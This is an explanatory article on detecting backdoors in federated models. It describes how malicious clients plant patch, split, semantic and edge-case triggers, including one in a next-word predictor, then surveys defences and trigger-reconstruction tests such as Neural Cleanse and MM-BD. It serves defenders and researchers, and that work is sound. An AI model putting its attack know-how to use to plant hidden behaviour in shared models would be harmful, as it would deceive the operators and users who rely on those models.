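# Testing a trained federated model for hidden backdoors

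## Federated training, backdoors and what the server holds when training ends

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the changes to a central server, which merges them into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind phones, which hold typed text and photos that could help improve a keyboard or a photo app, but much of which is too private to collect in a data centre. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's keyboard Gboard, Apple's assistant Siri and a risk-prediction service from WeBank, a Chinese online bank, among the products that use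 the method.

Federated training is designed to keep participants' data from the server, so nobody can check what a participant trained on. A dishonest participant can therefore teach the shared model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that ordinary testing does not reveal. A defender can screen contributions as they arrive or examine the combined model afterwards. How much that examination can reveal depends on how the model was trained and what else the server still has.

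### From one round to a finished model

The participants are the clients, and training runs in rounds. In the standard procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg), a round has three steps:

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current global model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data and sends back its update, the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received.
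3. The server averages the updates, counting clients with more data more heavily, and adds the average to the current model.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, write the last step as a weighted average, here with the round number $t$ added:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,(w_i - w_t)$$

$w_t$ is the global model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, at the start of round $t$. $S$ is the set of selected clients, $w_i$ is the model that client $i$ ended with, $n_i$ is the number of training examples client $i$ has, and $n_S$ is the total over all selected clients. If three clients hold 500, 300 and 200 examples, their updates count for 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The server must rely on each client to report $n_i$, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that a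 malicious client can gain influence by lying about it.

Training takes many such rounds. McMahan and colleagues spread CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, over 100 clients and used a tenth of them in each round. The global model reached 80% accuracy on test images after 280 rounds, 82% after 630 and 85% after 2,000. A model has converged when further rounds barely change it. Li and colleagues describe a life cycle in which the server stops training once the model performs as expected, and the service provider then publishes it. But Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues note in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that clients may keep updating a converged model for as long as it is in service. In that case, "the finished model" can only mean the version in use on a given day.

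### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only on inputs with a particular feature, called the trigger. The model assigns these inputs to a class the attacker chose, called the target class, and works normally on all others. For example, a driver-assistance model might read every road sign correctly except stop signs with a certain sticker, which it classifies as speed limit signs.

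Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one client can plant a backdoor in a federated model. Their attacker wanted the model to classify cars with certain features as birds. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the server selected one malicious client in one round. The global model's accuracy on the attacker's task rose immediately to almost 100%, then declined gradually as honest clients kept training. Accuracy on the main task did not suffer. Only mislabelling some training pictures failed in the same setting, because averaging dilutes one client's contribution. The attack worked because a client controls the whole update it sends, not just the data used to compute it.

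The simplest trigger is a patch, a small fixed pattern of pixels such as a coloured square in one corner. The attacker stamps it on training images, gives them the target label, and must later stamp it on any image they want the model to misclassify. In federated learning, an attacker can also split the trigger among several malicious clients, as in *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020). Each client trains on only one piece, such as one of several coloured rectangles. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes these pieces as local triggers that together form a stronger global one.

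Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, trained some image classifiers on a full trigger and others on its pieces, then tested the pieces one at a time. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece was, at the median, 86% as effective as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. None of the models trained on pieces needed all of them. So the split attack plants several small triggers that partly work alone, and a defender who checks only the assembled pattern is checking the wrong thing. Lian and colleagues also found that most of the extra strength reported for split triggers came from using more attackers. Their results cover patches in image classification and may not carry over to text.

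Semantic backdoors need no added pattern, because the trigger is something an unedited input can contain. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a striped wall. In a next-word predictor, they used the opening of a sentence, which the model then finished with the attacker's word. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses a person wearing black sunglasses, which the attacker edits into training photographs as part of the scene rather than an overlay. *XMAM* (2022) notes that a patch requires tampering both in training and in use, while a semantic backdoor requires none in use. Someone driving a green car can therefore trigger one without knowing it.

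Wang and colleagues used edge-case backdoors, which attach the wrong label to rare inputs. They taught a CIFAR-10 classifier to classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Formally, every input in the attacker's set has a probability of at most $p$ under the normal data distribution, where $p$ is small but above zero. Honest clients seldom hold such rare pictures, so their training does little to correct the error, and a defender's test set is unlikely to include any. A defender can search for a patch backdoor because one small pattern works on many different images, but the attacker adds no shared pattern to the airline pictures.

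### Two measures, and why the familiar one misses a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. In Lian and colleagues' definition, slightly simplified here, inputs that already belong to the target class do not count:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\,[\, f(x \oplus g) = y^* \mid y \neq y^* \,]$$

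Here $f$ is the model, $x \oplus g$ is an input $x$ with the trigger $g$ applied, $y$ is its true class and $y^*$ is the target class. Excluding inputs that already belong to the target class matters because the model can classify them as $y^*$ even when the attack fails. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, a patch attack failed completely, but its measured success was still 10% because a tenth of the images were birds, the target class. Papers differ on whether they exclude these inputs, so small attack success rates from different papers are not always comparable.

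The following figures are invented. They describe two classifiers tested on 10,000 images, 1,000 from each of ten classes.

| | Model without a backdoor | Model with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images classified correctly, out of 10,000 | 9,200 | 9,180 |
| Clean accuracy | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| Triggered images from the nine other classes assigned to the target class, out of 9,000 | 90 | 8,820 |
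| Attack success rate | 1.0% | 98.0% |

None of the ordinary images carries the trigger, so clean accuracy does not measure the backdoor. The attacker also trains on correctly labelled data to keep clean accuracy high. The gap of 0.2 points is smaller than the chance error for a test set this size, about 0.27 points. Attack success rate clearly distinguishes the two models, but only someone who has the trigger can compute it. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves have the trigger, but a defender does not, and this causes most of the difficulty of testing a finished model.

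### Why honest updates look unusual

An attacker's update is harder to detect on arrival because honest clients' updates also differ from one another. They differ because the clients' data are non-IID ("not independent and identically distributed"), meaning that the distribution of the data varies from client to client. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, distinguish differences in labels, in features and in quantity. For example, two people might photograph different things or use different cameras to photograph the same things, or one might take ten pictures and the other ten thousand.

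McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so most clients held only two digits. A client with only 3s and 7s will push the model towards answering 3 or 7. The client is training honestly, but from outside this resembles an attempt to favour a target class. Averaging still produced a good model, but more slowly. One network reached 99% accuracy in about 20 rounds when the data was shuffled, but needed more than 200 when it was sorted.

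This spread is an obstacle for defenders. Federated learning is meant to make use of unusual data, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that the server should by design accept even updates from inaccurate local models that lie far from the global one. An attacker's update can therefore go unnoticed among honest ones. Stricter filtering can exclude honest clients too. Wang and colleagues found that attempts to screen out edge-case attackers also removed honest clients whose data were merely diverse.

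### Secure aggregation

An update can also reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model whose update has non-zero entries only for the words the user has entered, so anyone who sees the update can tell which words those were. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that prevents this by letting the server compute the sum of a round's updates without seeing any single update. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the sum, which is all the averaging step needs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that the server then has no way to tell that a round included a malicious model, or who sent it. The protocol does hide the sender, but it does not necessarily hide the backdoor, because the server still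 has the combined model and can examine it.

### Defences before, during and after aggregation

Nguyen and colleagues sort defences by when they act. In defences that act before aggregation, the server compares the incoming updates and drops outliers or gives them less weight. Many of these methods assume that malicious updates resemble one another, and nearly all require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

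During aggregation, the server can limit any one client's influence by capping the size of each update, adding random noise, or taking the median instead of the mean. These methods don't require the server to identify which clients are malicious, but part of a malicious update usually gets through, and accuracy on the main task can drop.

After aggregation, the server reviews and amends the combined model. Nguyen and colleagues describe two methods for this stage. One removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that they contain the backdoor. The other erases the influence of clients the defender has already identified as malicious. Both methods are meant to repair the model, not to establish whether it has a backdoor. A more relevant method is BaFFLe, which the survey classifies as a defense used during aggregation. In BaFFLe, selected clients test the global model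 on their own private data and report whether it looks compromised, and the server then keeps or rejects it. This check actually happens after averaging, since the model being tested already combines the clients' updates.

### What is on the server at the end

The final weights are the only thing a server is sure to have when training ends. What else it has depends on the deployment. This matters because some of the survey literature treats a history of the participants as necessary for any defence at this stage.

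- Earlier global models. The server computed every one of them, with or without secure aggregation, so it could have kept them. FedAvg itself needs only the current one. Storage is rarely prohibitive for small models: the image classifier in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments has 2.7 million weights, or about 11 megabytes at four bytes each, and 2,000 rounds of it would fill some 22 gigabytes.
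- Individual updates. With ten clients a round, these would take ten times that space. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates after applying them and wrote that they "can (and should) be ephemeral". Under secure aggregation the server never had them. Some defences nevertheless presuppose an archive. Lian and colleagues list FedRecover, which rebuilds a model from the stored updates of past rounds.
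- Participation logs, meaning who took part in which round. The averaging step does not need to know where an update came from, and McMahan and colleagues suggested that clients could send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor. Commercial practice pulls the other way. In Li and colleagues' life cycle the provider rewards each participant according to its contribution, which is hard to do without some record. FoolsGold, a defence that looks for clients whose contributions are suspiciously alike over time, also needs to link each client's updates from round to round.
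- Clean data, that is, ordinary examples with trustworthy labels. One defence, FLTrust, requires the server to have a small set of these from the start. Wang and colleagues object that a set representative of the clients' data raises the very privacy concerns that federated learning is supposed to avoid. Public data can stand in, but the fit may be poor: as McMahan and colleagues observe, people do not write chat messages in the language of Wikipedia.

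## What is tested after aggregation, and the claim that past updates are needed

A server that has only the final weights can examine its model, but researchers disagree about whether it can determine if the model contains a backdoor. Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023) reviewed over 200 papers in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*. They concluded that a defence after aggregation checks the converged global model for a backdoor, and wrote that for this "the historical information gathered from the participant is necessarily needed". If they are right, a server that deleted its clients' updates, or never saw them because of secure aggregation, cannot test its own model. But "defence" covers several tasks, and some may need past updates while others do not.

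### Three questions

A post-aggregation test is a check on the combined global model. In symbols:

$$T(w, A) \in \{\text{backdoor},\ \text{no backdoor}\}$$

Here $w$ is the weights of the global model after averaging, and $A$ is whatever else the tester uses, such as clean data, earlier models or stored updates. The test can miss a backdoor or raise a false alarm. The server can run it after any round, not just the last. Screening one client's update is not a post-aggregation test, even if the server does it months later from an archive. Wan and colleagues claim that $A$ must include something from the clients' past contributions.

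Suppose twenty hospitals have trained a model to read X-rays, and their security officer suspects a backdoor. She might ask three questions:

- Does the model contain a backdoor? A yes is enough reason to withdraw it.
- Who planted it? She needs a name to expel the hospital responsible, or to find out whether someone broke into its systems.
- Can it be removed? If so, the hospitals can keep most of what they paid to train.

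She can answer some of these questions without the others. In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) tried only to detect backdoors. They reasoned that a server cannot stop clients from sending malicious updates unless it inspects each one, which secure aggregation rules out, so they settled for detecting a successful attack and letting honest participants react. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) sought to identify the attackers. Their method starts only after someone has found an input that the attacker caused the model to misclassify, and they treat finding that input as a separate problem. A server can also try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it or identifying who planted it, for instance by adding a little noise to every model it produces.

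Success means something different for each question. A detection method should miss few backdoors and raise few false alarms. A tracing method should identify the clients responsible without accusing honest ones. A removal method should lower the attack success rate without hurting clean accuracy. A low attack success rate after removal therefore does not show whether the same method would have detected the backdoor.

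### The reference model

Wan and colleagues' general scheme for defence after aggregation runs all three tasks together:

1. During training, the server stores values it receives from the clients.
2. It uses them to train a reference model.
3. It examines the converged global model against the reference and filters out anomalous contributions from suspicious clients.
4. With those clients' influence gone, the backdoor should be gone too.

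The description gives no formula for the comparison and no threshold for a suspicious difference. It also doesn't explain how the reference model is kept clean. If the server trains the reference on everything it stored, including the attacker's contributions, the reference will probably learn the same backdoor. The two models would then agree on triggered inputs, and the comparison would miss the backdoor. To exclude the attacker's contributions, the server would have to know which ones were the attacker's.

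The server could try leaving out one client at a time and comparing the resulting models. FedEraser, the method Wan and colleagues describe first, rebuilds a model without a chosen client about four times faster than retraining. With 100 clients, that would take about as long as 25 full training runs. If two clients had planted the same backdoor, each rebuilt model would still include contributions from at least one of them. The server would also have to find inputs for which the rebuilt models give different outputs, which is difficult without the trigger.

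The two designs that Wan and colleagues describe in detail don't attempt any of this, because both are removal methods. FedEraser, from *Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), takes the index of the client to be removed as an input. The other design subtracts the stored contributions of the malicious clients and then uses the original model to retrain what is left. Wan and colleagues write that FedEraser "must target the attacker client", which is hard in practice, and that the subtraction method also requires knowing the target clients, although attackers are normally stealthy.

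FedEraser may look like a test because it involves comparing two models. Wan and colleagues say that comparing the unlearned model's performance on clients' data with the original's eliminates the backdoor. In Liu and colleagues' paper, this comparison is an optional step before release, after the algorithm has already removed the client. The operator tries the rebuilt model on some clients' data and the original on others' to see how well each performs. This checks that the new model is fit for use, but it would not normally show whether the old one had a backdoor, because ordinary data contain no trigger.

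Wan and colleagues' own experiment also measured removal. They simulated 100 clients and four attacks, which succeeded 47% to 80% of the time with no defence. With FedEraser, their example of a defence after aggregation, the reported success rate was 0.24%. That is a strong result for removal, but they do not report how often defences at this stage miss backdoors or raise false alarms.

The survey's table of defences includes one method after aggregation that is labelled a "global model test". This method, BaFFLe, is marked as compatible with secure aggregation and therefore works without individual updates. It is a counterexample if "historical information gathered from the participant" means only stored updates, but not if the phrase also covers earlier global models, because BaFFLe compares each new model with its predecessors.

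In their survey, Wan and colleagues consider defence after aggregation particularly important for over-the-air federated learning, in which clients transmit simultaneously and the server receives only their combined signal. However, such a server has no individual updates to store. It could keep past global models, but neither of the two methods described in detail can run on those alone.

### What other surveys put at this stage

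Most other overviews define defence after aggregation as repair. *FAROS* (2026) describes it as purifying the global model after the server has accepted every client's contribution. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) lists two techniques, unlearning and deleting parts of the model's structure. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes methods that repair the model, and adds that they cannot detect attacks promptly and that identifying the attacker remains a challenge. These definitions do not obviously include a test that examines the model without changing it.

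Papers also disagree about which stage a defence belongs to. Wan and colleagues' table lists adding a small amount of random noise to the global model as a defence before aggregation, Nguyen and colleagues place it during aggregation, and *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, places it after aggregation. Wan and colleagues also list BaFFLe after aggregation in their table, but cite it among defences during aggregation when they discuss open problems. This is partly because a stage can refer either to what defenders examine or to when they examine it. BaFFLe examines a combined model, but does so during training.

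This affects the claim that past updates are needed, because what a stage seems to require depends on which methods a survey places there. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) includes trigger reconstruction, pruning, distillation and unlearning, and concludes that methods used after aggregation require extra clean data, which a server may not have when privacy is a priority. So one survey concludes that the stage requires past updates, and another paper concludes that it requires clean data. Both claims fit some of the methods, but neither shows that every possible test has the same requirement.

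### The argument in four premises

Wan and colleagues state their requirement without arguing for it at length. The best case for it combines points that many researchers accept:

1. Clean accuracy does not reveal a backdoor.
2. A test therefore needs either the trigger or something to compare the model with.
3. The server has neither the trigger nor the clients' data.
4. Only the record of training can supply the comparison.

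It follows that a test needs history.

Refuting the first premise would require showing that backdoors reliably lower overall accuracy by more than chance would, and that attackers cannot prevent this. A weaker finding would still help a defender. Andreina and colleagues expect a backdoor to change which classes the model gets wrong, even if the total number of errors barely changes. In the invented example above, the model with the backdoor made 20 more mistakes than the other model on 10,000 ordinary images. If all 20 were in a single class of 1,000 images, accuracy on that class would drop by two percentage points, ten times the overall drop. Errors by class on clean data can therefore contain evidence of a backdoor that overall accuracy hides. But a defender who sees 90% accuracy on one class still needs to know what accuracy to expect for that class, and so still needs a comparison.

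The claim that a test needs the trigger or something to compare the model with is easier to dispute. Trigger reconstruction needs neither a known trigger nor a second model. It searches for a small pattern that pushes most inputs into one class, then compares the model's classes to find one that is unusually easy to reach. If this works reliably on federated models, either the claim is false or "something to compare the model with" has to include the model itself, in which case history is no longer the only source of comparison.

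Ye and colleagues call trigger reconstruction impractical for federated learning because it takes too much computation, but they are considering a server that checks every client's model before averaging in each round. In McMahan and colleagues' longest CIFAR-10 run, with ten clients in each of 2,000 rounds, that would mean 20,000 searches, whereas testing the finished model takes one. Obioma and colleagues raise a more serious objection, reporting that methods of this kind struggle with triggers that blend into normal behaviour, especially edge-case backdoors. If so, reconstruction may show that past updates are unnecessary for detecting patch triggers without showing the same for edge-case backdoors, such as one triggered by images of Southwest Airlines planes.

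The third premise has two parts, and each can fail separately. Before release, usually only the attacker has the trigger. After release, a user may encounter an input containing the trigger and report the error, as Jia and colleagues assume. The server then has an example of the trigger, but only after the backdoor has done some damage. Successfully reconstructing the trigger would also provide an example, or at least a pattern with the same effect.

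The server doesn't need the clients' data if the clients will run the test themselves, and it may have some proxy data. Obioma and colleagues' defence gives the server only 64 clean samples, and they report that it works even when these come from a different distribution than the clients' data. But their server uses the samples to examine individual updates, so the result doesn't show that 64 samples are enough to test a finished model. Refuting the premise for a server acting alone would require showing that a post-aggregation test works with data the server could realistically get, including when clients' data are non-IID.

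The last premise is that only the record of training can supply the comparison. A counterexample would be a reference from outside that record, such as a model the server trained itself on public data. That model might differ from the federated one for many harmless reasons, which a test would have to separate from the effects of a backdoor. The premise also depends on the record supplying a good comparison. Even if some tests need the record, it may not be enough, because earlier models are a poor standard if they already contain the backdoor. Andreina and colleagues answer that backdoors planted very early tend to vanish while the model is still changing fast, which makes it reasonable to begin with some trust and extend it round by round. Wan and colleagues question how reliable historical values are when the server picks clients at random.

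### Four kinds of history

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that the server must keep clients' updates, because a record of training can include other kinds of information. The tracing algorithm of Jia and colleagues takes three separate inputs: the global models from certain rounds, the list of clients selected in each of those rounds, and the updates those clients sent. A server could also keep summaries that it computes or collects during training, and each kind of record could help answer different questions.

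| Kept from training | Finding a backdoor | Tracing it | Removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past global models | Compare the new model with older ones | Narrow it down to a round | Go back to an earlier model |
| Individual updates | Only by screening clients again | Estimate each client's influence | Rebuild or subtract |
| Participation logs | No help alone | Narrow it down to some clients | Show which rounds a client affected |
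| Summaries | Supply an expected range | Compare clients over time | Subtract a client's running total |

Past global models contain the least information about individual clients, since each combines many contributions, but they are a natural baseline for detecting a sudden change. Andreina and colleagues run recent models on a fixed test set and use the differences between them to limit how much the next one may differ. If the server can identify when a backdoor appeared, it can return to an earlier version and discard the training since then. The term "participant information" fits these models poorly, because the server computed them all itself.

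A server most obviously needs individual updates to trace an attack to the clients responsible. Jia and colleagues estimate how far each client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer on the misclassified input, and they need only the updates from selected rounds. FedEraser also stores updates at intervals. The case for keeping updates to find a backdoor is weaker. The server could search old updates for outliers, but it would then be screening clients after the fact, with the same difficulty in telling an attacker from an honest client with unusual data.

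Removal does not always require past updates either. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) separates methods that store past updates and global models from methods that work without past updates. *FedQUIT* (2024), for example, removes a client's influence using the current global model and that client's own data. This approach is less useful against an attacker, who has little reason to cooperate.

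Participation logs do not record what the model learned, so they cannot reveal a backdoor. They become useful once the server has found a backdoor and can tell which rounds strengthened it. Suppose ten of 100 clients are chosen at random for each round, and the server has identified three rounds in which a lone attacker was at work. An honest client has a one in a thousand chance of having taken part in all three, so the attacker is probably the only client who did. If several attackers took turns, there might be no client who took part in all three.

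Summaries could be much smaller than the records they replace. The server might keep the error rates for each class that clients report in each round, and use them to judge whether the latest model's errors are unusual. Or it might keep a running total of each client's updates. For the 11-megabyte model discussed earlier, totals for 100 clients would take 1.1 gigabytes, compared with about 220 gigabytes for all the updates from 2,000 rounds with ten clients each. *Federated Unlearning* (2024), a later survey, says that the subtraction method described by Wan and colleagues requires a full history of updates. But the subtraction uses only the sum of the updates, so a properly weighted running total should be enough for that step.

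The drawback is that the server must choose what to summarise before it knows what it will look for. Jia and colleagues' influence scores depend on the misclassified input, which may not turn up until long after training. A server that had kept only the totals could not work out how each update changed the model's output on that input.

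## Searching the finished model for a trigger

A patch backdoor creates a weakness that a defender can look for using only the model's weights. If a small sticker makes the model classify every road sign as a speed limit sign, then some small change to a picture moves any sign into that class. A defender can search for such a change without knowing what the sticker looks like. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test for users who download a trained model, or pay someone else to train one, and must decide whether to trust it. A server that kept only the final global model is in almost the same position.

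### One search for each class

The defender needs the model and some ordinary images. A candidate trigger has two parts: a pattern $d$, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask $m$, which sets how much of the pattern shows. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and values in between blend the two. The test then works as follows:

1. Pick a class $t$ and start with an arbitrary mask and pattern.
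2. Stamp them on the images and measure how far the model is from classifying all of these as $t$.
3. Adjust the mask and pattern slightly, so that more images move into $t$ while the mask stays small. Repeat until there is no further improvement.
4. Record the size of the mask, and do the same for every other class.
5. Look for a class whose mask is abnormally small.

For each class, the search solves

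$$\min_{m,\,d}\ \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot d)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $X$ is the set of images, $f$ is the model, whose weights stay fixed during the search, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The loss $\ell$ is high when the model assigns a stamped image to a class other than $t$. The last term adds up the mask values, which roughly counts the replaced pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the search could cover every image with a full picture of a speed limit sign, which would work on any model. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still moved more than 99% of the images to class $t$.

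Suppose a ten-class model produces masks of these sizes: 92, 101, 88, 97, 105, 90, 99, 94, 103 and 18. The median is 95.5. The distances from the median are 3.5, 5.5, 7.5, 1.5, 9.5, 5.5, 3.5, 1.5, 7.5 and 77.5, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 5.5. The anomaly index of a mask of size $s$ is

$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

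The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when sizes follow a normal distribution. For the mask of size 18, the index is 77.5 / (1.4826 × 5.5), or about 9.5, far above the usual cut-off of 2. The largest mask, 105, has an index of only 1.2. The test would ignore an unusually large mask even if its index were above the cut-off.

An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it, whereas a single odd value barely changes the median or the MAD. In this example, the standard deviation is 25.5, so the small mask is only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean. With ten values, no value can be more than about 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

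If the test finds a backdoor, it also gives the defender the likely target class and a patch that activates the backdoor. The defender can then estimate the attack success rate.

### How well reconstruction worked

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six image classifiers with backdoors. They planted four of the backdoors themselves, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image, and other researchers supplied the other two models. All six models had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts were below 2. The reconstructed patches caused more than 97.5% of images to be classified as the target class.

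The search finds a pattern that works, which may not be the attacker's pattern. For the four white squares, the reconstructed patch appeared in the right place but was often smaller. In one of the other two models, the attacker's trigger had a size of 3,481, while the reconstructed one had a size of only 311 and was elsewhere in the image. A defender who filters inputs for the reconstructed patch could therefore miss the real one. The search can also flag the wrong classes. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others.

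Search time grows with the number of classes. A ten-class model takes minutes, while searching all the classes of that face model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, at 14.6 seconds per class. The researchers cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones.

All of these models were centrally trained, and the searches used their training images, which a federated server never has. Wang, Yao and colleagues report that held-out test images worked about as well. That helps a server with good proxy data, but the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, and proxy data may not.

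### A test that needs no images

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, removed the need for images altogether. Their method uses the model's logits, the raw scores it computes for each class before choosing the highest. The margin of class $c$ on an input is its score minus the best score among the other classes. For each class, the method searches for the input with the largest possible margin:

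$$r_c = \max_{x}\ \Big[\, g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \Big]$$

Here $g_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ on input $x$. The search starts from random pixels and changes them step by step to increase the margin. The input can have any allowed pixel values and need not resemble a real picture. Wang, Xiang and colleagues repeated the search from 30 random starts for each class and kept the largest margin.

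The target class of a backdoor should have an unusually large $r_c$. Photographs of birds differ in species, angle and lighting, but a trigger looks much the same every time. A model repeatedly trained on the trigger learns to give the target class a very high score and to lower the other scores.

A simple linear model shows why. Let the score of class $c$ be $w_c \cdot x$, and suppose that the model classifies every training image correctly by a margin of at least $\tau$. For a clean image $x$ from class $s$, this means $(w_s - w_t)\cdot x \ge \tau$. The attacker adds a pattern $v$ to the same image and labels it $t$, so the model also learns $(w_t - w_s)\cdot(x+v) \ge \tau$. Adding the two inequalities gives

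$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \ \ge\ 2\tau$$

The pattern must cancel the evidence for the true class $s$ and also provide enough evidence for the wrong class $t$, so on its own it favours $t$ over $s$ by at least twice the margin guaranteed for an ordinary image. Deep networks aren't linear, so this is only an intuition for them and doesn't prove that the test works.

The last step is to decide whether the largest margin is too large. The method fits a probability distribution to the margins of all the other classes and calculates

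$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $H_0(r_{\max})$ is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below the largest margin. The exponent corrects for having picked the largest of several values. With ten classes, a margin at the 99th percentile gives $p = 0.086$, which is not enough at the usual threshold of 0.05. A margin at the 99.9th percentile gives $p = 0.009$, and the method reports a backdoor.

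### Detection rates and false alarms

Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared several methods on centrally trained CIFAR-10 models, with 30 models for each type of attack. A detection counted only if the method also identified the right target class. The table gives the percentage of backdoors detected, first for triggers that worked on images from all nine other classes, then for triggers that worked on images from only one.

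| Trigger | Neural Cleanse, nine classes | MM-BD, nine classes | Neural Cleanse, one class | MM-BD, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patterned patch | 97 | 100 | 93 | 90 |
| Single-colour patch | 77 | 100 | 90 | 77 |
| Noisy patch blended into the image | 33 | 100 | 37 | 87 |
| One altered pixel | 37 | 100 | 57 | 83 |
| Faint chessboard across the image | 100 | 90 | 67 | 87 |

Neural Cleanse did well on most of the patch triggers it was designed for, but it missed about two thirds of the blended triggers. MM-BD was more consistent because it makes no assumption about how the attacker applies the trigger. The comparison comes from MM-BD's own developers, though they say they chose thresholds to suit the competing methods.

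False alarms were common. Neural Cleanse, using ten images per class, flagged 13 of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models, a much worse result than in its original paper. One likely reason is that each model has ten classes, and any of them can trigger a false alarm. Even if mask sizes were normally distributed, about one clean ten-class model in five would have at least one mask more than two standard deviations below the average.

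MM-BD flagged four of the 30 clean CIFAR-10 models. It flagged none of the 30 clean CIFAR-100 models, where 100 classes give it more margins for estimating what is normal. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 eliminated false alarms on CIFAR-10 but reduced the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%.

MM-BD was also faster, averaging 27 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse. At those speeds, scanning the global model every 50 rounds of a 2,000-round run would take a server 18 minutes in total with MM-BD or 3.4 hours with Neural Cleanse.

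Neither method requires the server to wait until training ends, which partly answers an objection in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025). The paper argues that post-training detectors suit federated learning poorly, because finding a backdoor at the end means all the earlier training was wasted. Even a late discovery has some value, since the operator can still withhold the model.

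### What this means for past updates

Neural Cleanse uses the final weights and some images, while MM-BD uses only the final weights. In both cases, $A$, as defined earlier, contains no updates, participation logs or earlier global models. Both tests compare each class with the other classes of the same model. Wan and colleagues claim that checking a converged model necessarily requires historical information from participants. This is therefore wrong as a general claim about detection, although it could still be true of backdoors that these searches miss.

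A federated model is the same kind of object as a centrally trained one, so both methods can run on it. Their accuracy on federated models is less certain, because both papers tested only centrally trained models and federated training could affect the results in several ways.

A scan can miss a weak backdoor. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested MM-BD against an attack that leaves all training labels correct, at four levels of poisoning. MM-BD detected the backdoor in all ten models when the attack success rate was 94%, in eight at 88%, in six at 65%, and in one at 11%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' one-round backdoor weakened gradually as honest clients kept training, so a scan long after such an attack might miss a backdoor that still works on half of all triggered inputs.

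MM-BD may also flag a clean model as backdoored if its training data was unbalanced, because a model trained on far more images of one class than of the others can become overconfident about that class. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues enlarged one class and kept the other nine at 1,000 images each, the method handled moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when it was severe. Someone training a model centrally can count the images in each class and rebalance them, but a federated server usually doesn't know the totals. Non-IID data doesn't necessarily cause this problem, because clients' datasets can differ widely and still be balanced when combined.

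Random noise seems to be less of a problem. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained five backdoored models with differential privacy, which limits the influence of individual examples and adds noise. All the margins shrank, but MM-BD still detected all five backdoors. The experiment was small, and accuracy on clean images was only 58%, so the result is weak evidence about models that anyone would deploy.

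### Where a federated defender gets images

A server needs images to reconstruct triggers, and public photographs are the simplest substitute for the clients' data. The search formula does not include the images' true labels, so unlabelled photographs could work. But mask sizes depend on the images. If twenty hospitals trained a model on adults' chest X-rays and the server only has children's, a small mask for one class might reflect the difference between the two groups rather than a backdoor.

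Some federated defences assume that the server can use images that poorly match the clients' data. *Coward* (2025) describes a server that has none of the clients' data but can use any images from outside their distribution. However, it screens clients' models before averaging, so it doesn't show that such images work for reconstructing a trigger from the finished model.

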